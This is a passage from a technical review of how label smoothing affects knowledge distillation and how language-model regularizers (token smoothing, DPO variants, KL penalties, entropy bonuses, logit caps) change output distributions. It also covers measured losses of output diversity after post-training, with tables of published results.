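| Birds, MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| | Smoothed | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| English to German | Ordinary | 24.9 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
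| | Smoothed | 25.1 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 6.5 |

The ResNet-18 student on ImageNet follows the pattern they describe. It does equally well with either teacher at T = 1, but about three points worse with the smoothed teacher at T = 2 and T = 3. (An appendix to the same paper gives 68.8% and 67.7% with the smoothed teacher at those temperatures, which would make the gaps 2.6 and 1.9 points.) The ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students on the bird dataset show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller effect on CIFAR-100, where the smoothed teacher's disadvantage grew from 0.2 points at T = 2 to 0.3 at T = 4 and 0.6 at T = 6.

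Chandrasegaran and colleagues advise using a smoothed teacher at T = 1, and their figures support this reasonably well. When each teacher is used at its best temperature, the smoothed teacher's student does slightly better in five of the six comparisons in the table and slightly worse in the other, with MobileNetV2. A developer who tunes the temperature on these tasks therefore loses little or nothing by smoothing the teacher.

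### Where the temperature explanation falls short

Diffusion does not easily explain all the experiments it is meant to reconcile. Chandrasegaran and colleagues write that Müller and colleagues saw worse students at high temperatures. That fits the digit experiment, where the student matched the teacher's logits by squared error, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. But on CIFAR-10, distillation from the smoothed teachers always used T = 1, where diffusion should be slight, and it still gave no gain over training the student directly with label smoothing.

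Different baselines explain part of this. Müller and colleagues asked whether a smoothed teacher's student beats a student trained with label smoothing alone, while the later papers compare two teachers. However, some of the later results can answer the earlier question. When teacher and student are both ResNet-50s, the smoothed teacher is itself a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing alone. On the birds, where teachers and students trained for equally long, Chandrasegaran and colleagues' smoothed teacher reached 82.1% and its student 83.7%. Shen and colleagues found 81.5% and 82.4%. So in this setting a smoothed teacher did give its student something that smoothing alone did not. (The ImageNet results look similar, but there the students trained for 200 epochs and the teachers for 90.)

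How completely the teacher fits its training images might also matter, though the bird results don't fit this idea well. The CIFAR-10 teacher classified nearly all its training images correctly, and its outputs could settle close to the fixed smoothed targets. ImageNet is harder, and the poodle probabilities show that the smoothed teacher there kept a good deal of structure. On the 200 bird classes, a teacher that matched its smoothed targets exactly would have an average entropy of 0.85. The smoothed bird teacher's entropy on training images was 0.89, so it was apparently close to a full fit, yet its students did well at T = 1. Other differences might explain the results, since Müller and colleagues used α of at least 0.15 instead of 0.1, only ten classes, and a student with a very different architecture. No experiment has varied these one at a time.

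Diffusion also doesn't explain why the size of the effect varies so much. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 student scored 0.4 points higher under the smoothed teacher than under the ordinary one at T = 3, and 0.3 points higher at T = 64. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, fell from 69.9% at T = 1 to 58.2% at T = 3 under the smoothed teacher, but only from 68.9% to 68.5% under the ordinary one. Small students might lose more accuracy because they cannot match the teacher closely, but this isn't a full explanation, since ConvNeXt-T, a network about as large as the teacher, also fell from 86.9% to 83.6% on the bird dataset.

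Much of the drop may have a simpler cause. The same temperature softens a smoothed teacher far more than an ordinary one, because smoothing has already narrowed the gap between the correct logit and the rest. A teacher that fits smoothed ImageNet targets exactly gives the correct class a probability of 90% at T = 1, but only 9% at T = 2 and 2% at T = 3, because each of the other 999 classes gains a little. A ratio of 100 between two probabilities shrinks to 10 at T = 2 and to 4.6 at T = 3, yet Chandrasegaran and colleagues treat the small probabilities of the other classes as negligible at any temperature. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single teacher, whose logits vary so much in size that one fixed temperature leaves some soft labels with little information about other classes and makes other labels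 resemble noise.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested for this in an appendix. On the bird dataset, the smoothed teacher at T = 3 had an average entropy of 5.12, close to the maximum of 5.30, while the ordinary teacher's was 4.16. They raised the ordinary teacher's temperature to 5.64, which brought its entropy to 5.12, and compared the students again.

| Student (birds) | Smoothed teacher, T = 3 | Ordinary teacher, T = 3 | Ordinary teacher, equally soft |
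|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 |

They present this as proof that softness cannot explain the results, because the smoothed teacher is still behind. But the gaps shrank from 2.6 to 0.5 points and from 2.3 to 0.4, so about four fifths of the apparent harm came from comparing targets of unequal softness. Anyone with the teacher's outputs can undo the softness by choosing a lower temperature, so only the remaining half point could reflect information that no temperature can recover.

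They also compared the teachers at T = 64, where both have an entropy of 5.298 and the smoothed teacher's ResNet-18 student is 6.4 points behind. The matching entropies don't establish that the teachers are equally soft, because entropy hardly changes near its maximum. Two teachers whose entropies agree to three decimals can still differ severalfold in how strongly they favour one class over another.

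Translation is the clearest exception. Both teachers' students get steadily worse as the temperature rises, but the smoothed teacher's student stays 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU ahead up to T = 3. The students rank the same way on English to Russian. At T = 64 both students are useless. High temperatures evidently hurt distillation of these models, but no more with smoothed teachers than with ordinary ones, so the paper's claim that translation supports the diffusion account is too strong.

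Müller and colleagues had given reasons to expect a different result in translation. Because their translation model has more tokens than dimensions, its token templates cannot all be equally far apart. The model also predicted only about 80% of the tokens in its own training set correctly, so a student can learn from the errors of either teacher, and they thought it unclear which would teach better. Those reasons may explain why smoothing does no harm in translation, but not why it helps slightly or why the advantage persists at temperatures that remove it in the bird experiments.

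### How much survives smoothing

If label smoothing removed everything but the class from a teacher's outputs, no distillation method could produce a better student than label smoothing alone. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*. They wanted to protect commercial models from copying, and they call a teacher undistillable if no method produces a student that beats one trained with label smoothing.

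Standard distillation from a smoothed teacher beat that baseline in only two of six teacher-student pairs, which agrees with Müller and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. But when Ye and colleagues tried seven distillation methods and kept the best, it beat the baseline in all six. The margins ranged from 0.05 to 0.87 points, with four above 0.3. Picking the best of seven methods inflates these margins, so the smallest mean little. Some useful information evidently remains in a smoothed teacher's outputs, though standard distillation often fails to use it.

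They then trained teachers with a penalty on within-class variation. It pushes the outputs for images of one class towards their average, at whichever temperature makes the difference largest. None of the seven methods beat label smoothing with these teachers, in any pair. On CIFAR-100 their test outputs were also less soft than a smoothed teacher's, with an average entropy of 0.10 against 0.15. This is good evidence for the mechanism that Müller and colleagues proposed, because removing within-class variation took away what distillation adds without making the outputs softer. Ordinary label smoothing doesn't remove enough of that variation to have this effect. The study's main gap is that it includes no students of ordinary teachers, so it cannot show how much worse smoothing made the students.

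### Calibration as a confounder

Smoothing also makes a teacher less overconfident, which may help its students. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students from 17 teachers on CIFAR-100 and found that better calibrated teachers had more accurate students. The teacher's calibration error, averaged over all classes, accounted for 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one student architecture and 90% for another, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%.

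A correlation over 17 teachers of different designs could have many causes, so they also divided the teacher's logits by an extra factor of 1.5 before distilling as usual, leaving the student's logits unchanged. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6% for a ResNet-18 student and from 68.6% to 71.6% for a MobileNetV1 student. Most teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100 also improved.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to calibration, but reduced overconfidence fits one of their own cases better. In a pair with a ShuffleNetV1 student, the extra temperature made the teacher underconfident and raised its calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student improved from 72.7% to 73.7%. An overconfident teacher adds little because its output is close to the ordinary label, which the student already has.

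This study neither supports nor refutes the erasure account, because Kim and colleagues did not try label smoothing. They calibrated teachers by rescaling logits or by training on blended images. Dividing the logits by 1.5 preserves all their information, so the gains show that softness matters when the information is held constant. Calibration is therefore a confounder in the dispute. At T = 1 a smoothed teacher is suitably soft and an ordinary one is too confident, which favours the smoothed teacher and could hide a loss of detail. Raising the temperature removes that advantage by softening the ordinary teacher, and by T = 3 the smoothed teacher is too soft.

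The bird experiments partly test whether the ordinary teacher's overconfidence explains the smoothed teacher's lead. At T = 1.48, the ordinary teacher is as soft as the smoothed one is at T = 1. The smoothed teacher's lead then shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.1 with the ResNet-18 student, as this explanation predicts, but grows from 0.8 to 1.1 with the ResNet-50 student. So overconfidence accounts for most of the lead with the ResNet-18 student but not for the lead with the ResNet-50 student, and the wider separation of similar classes could still explain the rest.

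### Accuracy is a weak test of what the student learned

All these experiments judge a teacher by its student's accuracy on a full-sized dataset. This can miss a real loss of information, because a student can match a distilled student's accuracy without learning anything specific from a teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares distillation with two controls that have no teacher: label smoothing, and distillation with the teacher's outputs replaced by a uniform distribution. Both controls matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy, but only the distilled students came to resemble the teacher, particularly in the mistakes they made.

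The amount of training data matters too. According to *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), label smoothing and distillation bring similar gains when students train on all of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but distillation makes better use of the data when they train on only part of it. With plenty of labelled images, a student can learn how classes resemble each other from the images themselves, so a teacher that has lost this detail does little harm. The bird dataset is small, but its networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, so it is not a clean test of scarcity.

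Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s would be a much more sensitive test, because their student relied on the small probabilities that label smoothing pushes towards a constant. None of the studies in this dispute repeated the experiment with a smoothed teacher.

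## Do the regularizers used on language models act the same way?

Most of them act differently. An image classifier loses detail under label smoothing because every photograph of a class has the same target. Text can often continue in several ways, so a language model trained on smoothed tokens can still show which continuations are likely. In preference training, conservative DPO instead smooths the label for which of two answers is preferred, and a KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model whose probabilities already contain a great deal of detail. A KL-penalized model can still rank answers differently from its reference model, and changing the temperature cannot then restore the original ranking.

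### Smoothing the next token

On text, label smoothing works as it does on images, with a smoothed target at each position and the K tokens of the vocabulary in place of K classes. Suppose the training text contains many passages like "She drank a cup of", and 60% of them continue with "tea". Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over these passages equals the loss against their average target. If the model treats the passages alike, it minimises the loss by matching that average:

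q = (1 − α)p + α/K

Here p is how often a token follows in the data, and q is the probability the model gives it. Anyone who knows α and K can solve for p:

p = (q − α/K) / (1 − α)

*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) uses both equations for machine translation. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) derives the same mixture for fine-tuning large language models.

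The table applies the equations to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with α = 0.1. The last column shows the inversion's result when the model's q is 1% too high.

| Next token | Frequency p | Smoothed q | Recovered p if q is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.540001 | 0.606 |
| cocoa | 0.001 | 0.000901 | 0.00101 |
| broth | 0.0001 | 0.000091 | 0.000101 |
| ink | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |
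| gravel | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0009 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

"Cocoa" is 10 times as likely as "broth" before smoothing and 9.9 times as likely afterwards, so a student or an auditor could read that difference almost as well as before. Differences become harder to recover near the floor of α/K, here 10⁻⁶. In the data "ink" is a thousand times as likely as "gravel", but in the smoothed model it is less than twice as likely. The order is preserved, and the smoothing could still be inverted with exact numbers, but in practice a 1% error in q makes "gravel" look twelve times as likely as it is. Token smoothing is therefore recoverable for likely and moderately unlikely tokens, but information about tokens far below the floor is nearly lost from the logits. Some of the probabilities that Hinton and colleagues found useful for handwritten digits were that small.

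Changing the temperature cannot undo this kind of smoothing. Smoothing leaves the gap between the logits of "tea" and "cocoa" at 6.4 but shrinks the gap between "cocoa" and "gravel" from 13.8 to 6.8. A temperature low enough to restore the second gap would also double the first.

The same equation holds for image classifiers, where p is usually much simpler. Every label for the BMW photograph is "BMW", so the inversion returns 1 for that class and 0 for both "garbage truck" and "carrot". It cannot recover the likeness between a BMW and a truck because the label frequencies never reflected it. In text, the label frequencies contain part of what a student model should learn.

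In their appendix on translation, Müller and colleagues draw a similar contrast between classifiers that fit nearly all their training labels and a translation model that got only about 80% of its training tokens right. The translation model also has too few dimensions for full erasure. Placing K points at equal distances from each other takes K − 1 dimensions, so with 512 dimensions, at most 513 of the roughly 30,000 token templates could be arranged this way. Newer models have the same imbalance. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the smoothed activations in the translation plots tended towards tight clusters. Müller and colleagues left distillation for translation to later work, so the appendix gives reasons to expect less damage but does not measure it.

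Fine-tuning can bring a language model closer to the classifier's situation. A long prompt followed by half an answer usually occurs only once in the data, and a large model trained on it several times may memorise the next token instead of averaging over similar passages. Then p is 1 for that token, and the ideal solution puts every other token at the floor, 13.7 below it in logits (for K = 100,000 and α = 0.1). If the memorised token after "a cup of" were "tea", then "coffee" and "gravel" would become equally unlikely. The amount of information that smoothing removes depends on how closely the model fits its examples, which differs between a short fine-tuning run on varied data and a long one on a small set.

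The fine-tuning experiments do not show how often this happens, because they measure answer quality, not the detail in the logits. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets with α = 0.1. Smoothing changed accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by about one percentage point at most and improved calibration. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five values of α between 0.03 and 0.20 on a three-billion-parameter model learning to use tools. Smoothing gained at most about three points over ordinary fine-tuning, and some values did worse. Softened targets that varied with the context did better than all five values, so the benefit of soft targets in that task did not come from softness alone.

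### How well does the inversion work?

Liang and colleagues tested the inversion on real translation models, trained with α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The models translated by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at every step. Smoothing multiplies the probability of each likely token by about 0.9, which lowers its log-probability by 0.105, so long translations lose more than short ones. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker, whose probability cannot fall below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. In a perfectly smoothed model, every translation longer than about 120 tokens would score worse than an empty one.

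To correct this, they subtracted α/K from every probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Some results were negative because the trained models had not reached the ideal solution, which contains no probability below α/K. When the search kept 200 partial translations, the correction raised translation scores by 0.2 to 0.9 BLEU on four language pairs. Subtracting up to a thousand times as much usually raised scores further, for a total gain of up to 2.8 BLEU. A subtraction that large no longer recovers p, but it discards unlikely tokens, which helps the search for other reasons.

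Translation scores are weak evidence of whether the original probabilities were recovered. A calibration test in the same paper is more informative. It adds up the probability that a model gives to its 200 best translations of a sentence.

| Language pair | Smoothed | Smoothed, after subtracting α/K | Trained without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| English to French | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.098 |

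The inversion closes a little over half of the gap between the smoothed model and the unsmoothed one. The individual token probabilities may be closer than these totals suggest, because small errors at each token multiply over a sentence and two separately trained models may not have learned the same p. Still, the formula works only approximately on a trained model.

Müller and colleagues' translation results confirm that adjusting the temperature is no substitute for the inversion. They compared the average −log probability of the correct token in a smoothed and an ordinary model over a range of temperatures, and the smoothed model was worse at every temperature. They also quote earlier results for the same type of model, in which smoothing raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. This corresponds to an increase of 0.05 in the average −log probability, about half of the 0.105 that the ideal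 solution adds for a likely token. The increase may have been smaller because the smoothed model overfit less.

### Smoothing a preference

Preference training offers a different place to smooth. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where raters have preferred answer w and rejected answer l. Let π be the new model's probability for a whole answer and ρ the reference model's. The margin

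m = ln(π(w)/ρ(w)) − ln(π(l)/ρ(l))

measures how far the new model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. DPO treats σ(βm) as the model's probability that w is the better answer, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its loss is −ln σ(βm). If raters always prefer w, this loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever the value of β. The constraint that should hold the model near its reference then has no effect on the final solution, and only the end of training stops the margin from growing.

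Conservative DPO gives the opposite preference a weight of ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(βm) − ε ln σ(−βm)

The derivative of this loss with respect to βm is σ(βm) − (1 − ε). It is zero when the model's preference probability equals 1 − ε, which happens at

m = ln((1 − ε)/ε) / β

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the margin is ln 9/0.1, or about 22 nats (a nat is a unit on the natural-log scale). The numerator is the logit gap that label smoothing gives a two-class classifier when α = 2ε. Compared with the reference model, the new model has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This factor applies to whole answers, and the change per token is much smaller. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the entire shift comes from raising its probability, each token gains 0.11 nats on average and becomes about 12% more likely.

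Conservative DPO therefore smooths the preference label, not the token targets. It does not give every token in the vocabulary the same minimum probability, or push "cocoa" and "gravel" toward being equally likely. Compared with ordinary DPO, it limits how far the model moves from the reference model, which should preserve more of the reference model's distribution.

A fixed ε can remove differences in the strength of preferences. If each pair has one label and the model fits them all, a near tie and an obvious choice end with the same margin of 22 nats. If the model instead averages over similar pairs on which raters disagree, the effect resembles token smoothing. Where a share s of raters prefers w, the model's preference probability becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)s, so 0.8 becomes 0.74, and anyone who knows ε can recover s. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same relation for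 ordinary DPO when annotators reverse their labels at random at rate ε. The two results agree because the conservative loss equals the average ordinary DPO loss under such reversals.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a version that avoids the flattening by replacing the fixed ε with a separate soft label for each pair. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, then at β = 0.1 the target margin is 8.5 nats instead of 22. But recording preferences accurately does not always make a better model. In a small test with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO reproduced the training data faithfully and kept its highest probability peak in a low-reward region, while ordinary DPO moved probability to high-reward actions.

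Robust DPO looks similar on paper and works in the opposite direction. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that some labels are already reversed and correct for it. Their loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.1 the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. Averaged over random reversals, the terms from wrong labels cancel and leave the loss that clean labels would have given. When the model's preference probability for the labelled answer is P, the gradient pushing the two answers apart is proportional to 1 − P in ordinary DPO, 0.9 − P in conservative DPO and 1.125 − P in robust DPO. The conservative gradient reaches zero at P = 0.9, but the robust gradient never does. Conservative DPO therefore keeps the model closer to its reference than ordinary DPO does, while robust DPO moves it further away on any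 single pair.

Robust DPO gets better results than conservative DPO when labels are noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preference labels. The average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared conservative with ordinary DPO on three newer models and seven sets of prompts, without adding noise. Conservative DPO had the lower win rate in 18 of the 21 comparisons. These experiments did not test whether the logits of a model trained with conservative DPO would make a better teacher, but they help explain why a developer might not choose conservative DPO for quality alone.

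### Pulling towards a reference model

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖ρ). The best solution has a simple form. If shifting a little probability from one answer to another could still improve the total, the solution would not be the best one. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer y, where r is the reward. Solving for π gives

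π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form through statistical physics and control theory, from which research on language models largely rediscovered it. DPO has the same solution in principle, with a reward that it infers from the pairs.

Suppose a reference model gives three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only B has a reward, of 0.1, and β is 0.05. The solution multiplies B's probability by e², or about 7.4, and rescales all three to 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. B is now more likely than A, so no temperature can restore the original probabilities.

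A developer who has kept the reference model can use its probabilities to recover the change and work out what the training rewarded: β ln(π/ρ) is 0.1 higher for B than for A or C, which is exactly the difference in reward. An outsider who has only the aligned model sees 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07 and cannot tell whether B was likely from the start or became so through the reward, so for the outsider this information is lost from the logits. Even the developer gets back only the reference model, which has usually been through instruction tuning and is not the base model.

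The penalty preserves the relative probabilities of wrong or unrewarded answers, whereas label smoothing would push those probabilities towards equality. For example, A is 2.5 times as likely as C in the reference model and remains so afterwards. If no answer earned a reward, the solution would be the reference model, so the penalty removes nothing by itself. The reward changes the distribution, and a larger β makes that change smaller.

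The same holds for individual tokens. Suppose A and C begin with "Yes" and B begins with "No". The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, and the penalized model gives it 0.24. But after "Yes", A and C have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 under both models. In general, a token's log-probability changes by the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might generate after it, plus a constant shared by every token at that position. The correction depends on the context, so an outsider cannot learn it once and apply it everywhere.

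Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, nevertheless attribute the loss of variety in aligned models to the KL penalty. They show that when 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, the ideal solution for β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, about a million. The calculation is correct, but a weaker penalty would make this factor larger, and with no penalty the majority's answer would get all the probability. A reward that is large relative to β narrows the distribution. Their more useful point is that β sets both the pull towards the reference model and the spread of the answers.

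Preserving the reference model's ratios can also preserve a very uneven distribution. If one correct answer of 100 tokens is 10% more likely than another at every token, the reference model gives it nearly 14,000 times the probability. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that two correct answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio under the ideal solution. A correct answer that was rare in the reference model therefore stays rare. This fits the argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the ideal solution itself tends to concentrate on few answers.

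Trained models may also miss the ideal solution. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning covered both regions at every non-zero β they tried. A language model has far more possible answers and cannot represent every distribution over them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this matters when β is small because the ideal solution is then roughly the reference model restricted to correct answers, which the network may be unable to express. A model that always gives the same correct answer is easy to express, and at small β its perfect reward outweighs its distance from the reference model. Training can therefore drift towards a few answers even though the ideal solution keeps every correct answer. The paper's prediction is qualitative and does not specify the β at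 which a given model would collapse.

A stronger penalty prevents this, but on some tasks it also lowers the share of problems solved. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty (β = 0.3) kept the answers as varied as before training, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same β cut that rate to 20.7%, while a method that replays known correct solutions reached 81.6%. Keeping the model close to the reference model is useful only where the reference model already produces some good answers.

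### Entropy bonuses and logit caps

An entropy bonus is the reinforcement learning counterpart of the confidence penalty. It is a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model, so the ideal solution is proportional to exp(r/β) alone. It is the reinforcement learning method closest to label smoothing.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight η and a separate pull towards the reference model ρ with weight β. The solution is proportional to ρ(y)^(β/η) × exp(r(y)/η). The table shows the result of each method for answers A, B and C, again with a reward of 0.1 for B.

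| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Entropy bonus alone, weight 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Separate weights, η = 0.1 and β = 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

With the entropy bonus alone, A and C become equally likely, so the result no longer shows that the reference model preferred A. With separate weights, the distribution is flatter than under the KL penalty and A remains more likely than C, but B is still the most likely. The extra entropy acts like a temperature of η/β applied to whole answers, so it cannot restore the order either.

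How much the erasure matters depends on the size of the bonus. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they study. A small bonus has little influence in a short run that starts from a detailed model. A and C are equal at the optimum, but such a run may never approach it.

Logit capping changes the network's final calculation instead of the loss. The soft version replaces each logit z with c × tanh(z/c), which is nearly z for small values and approaches c for large ones. With c = 30, logits of 40 and 50 become 26.1 and 27.9. Capping preserves the order of the logits, and because tanh has an inverse, anyone with the capped logits and the value of c can recover the originals up to rounding error. Log-probabilities are not enough, because they give the capped logits only up to an unknown additive constant,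 and the inverse depends on that constant. But the model was trained with the capped logits and still uses them, so a student or an auditor may not need the originals.

Huang and colleagues suggest that capping logits allowed Gemma 2 2B to become overconfident in fine-tuning, and that label smoothing could then correct this. But a cap alone makes a model less confident, because it can only shrink logits. They compare Gemma 2 2B with the earlier Gemma 2B, and the two models differ in more than the cap.

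### Which of these methods are in use?

Published accounts of what developers do are incomplete, and some come from researchers outside the companies. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had not yet widely adopted label smoothing for fine-tuning large language models. One obstacle is memory, because the smoothed loss needs the sum of all the logits at every position, and some of the most memory-efficient programs for computing cross-entropy do not support smoothing. For a batch of 8,192 tokens on Gemma 2 2B, smoothing doubled the memory that a standard compiled program needed for the loss and its gradients, from 8 to 16 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues' own program needed about 1.2 gigabytes with or without smoothing, so this obstacle may not last. They also give Gemma 2 as an example of a model family with capped logits.

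Reference models are more common in preference training. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, both for DPO and for reinforcement learning from human preferences. In 2026, Nicolicioiu and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning does not always include an explicit KL penalty. They add that a model trained without one typically stays close to its starting point anyway, because developers rarely train it to convergence. These are general remarks, not survey results, so they don't establish which regularizers were used in any particular commercial model of 2025 or 2026. If the developer of an aligned model publishes neither the training loss nor the reference model, an outsider cannot tell from the logits alone which of these corrections would apply.

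## Can raising the temperature restore what alignment narrowed?

Aligned models give much less varied answers than their base models, and in tests so far, raising the temperature has recovered little of that variety. It can also make the answers worse. One reason, shown in the KL-penalized example above, is that training can change which answers are more likely than others, and no temperature can restore the original ranking. But much of the measured narrowing appears earlier, when developers train a base model on example answers, and output regularizers seem to account for little of it.

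### How much narrower, and after which stage?

Three studies followed open models through their training, and each measured variety differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from versions of Olmo 3, a family of seven-billion-parameter models. They converted the answers to embeddings, vectors that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They compared 200 draws with the stated distribution using total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Ziaei (2026), in *The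 Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the spread of simulated survey answers with the spread among real people.

| Model line and measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, distance between answers (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, distance between answers (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
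| OLMo-2, distance from the stated distribution (higher is worse) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3, spread relative to people's | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, came with the largest loss of variety in three of the four lines. The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models. The Instruct line started from that fine-tuned Think model, and further supervised training on examples from more sources raised its variety from 38% to 62%. DPO then lowered variety by 23 points in the Instruct line and by 4 in the Think line, where little variety remained.

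Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of its variety. But those models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for the finished Think model. (Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6, so the percentages might differ at T = 1.)

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following checkable instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and less than 10% on another.

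Further training doesn't always narrow a model. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra pretraining tokens but no instruction tuning, scored 0.17 on the test by Jang and colleagues, close to the base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. Jang and colleagues also gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model, and the distance from the stated distribution grew as they added more.

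Base models are also somewhat narrow. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three base models the first few tokens of passages from their own training data. Ordinary sampling produced 8% to 12% fewer distinguishable continuations than the original text contained, by an entropy-based count. A method that fully restored a base model's variety would therefore still produce less varied text than the model was trained on.

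### Survey answers from twelve countries

Ziaei used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions about family, religion, politics and morals. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words and asked the model for that person's answer as a number. The test had 10,000 respondent-question pairs, covering twelve countries and six questions. Ziaei ran eleven existing models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Llama and Tulu versions in the table. Ziaei also ran five models fine-tuned on other questions from the survey.

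The measure is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, averaged over countries and questions. A ratio of 0.50 means half the standard deviation and a quarter of the variance. Only the Llama base model had a ratio above 1. The other ten existing models ranged from 0.58 (GPT-4o) to 0.87 (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The next table shows the effects of fine-tuning on the survey. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

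| Model and method | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised | 0.73 | 0.68 | 38.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 0.73 | 0.62 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO rewarding accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO rewarding common answers | 0.73 | 0.21 | 38.4 | 47.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 0.64 | 0.50 | 49.7 | 57.9 |

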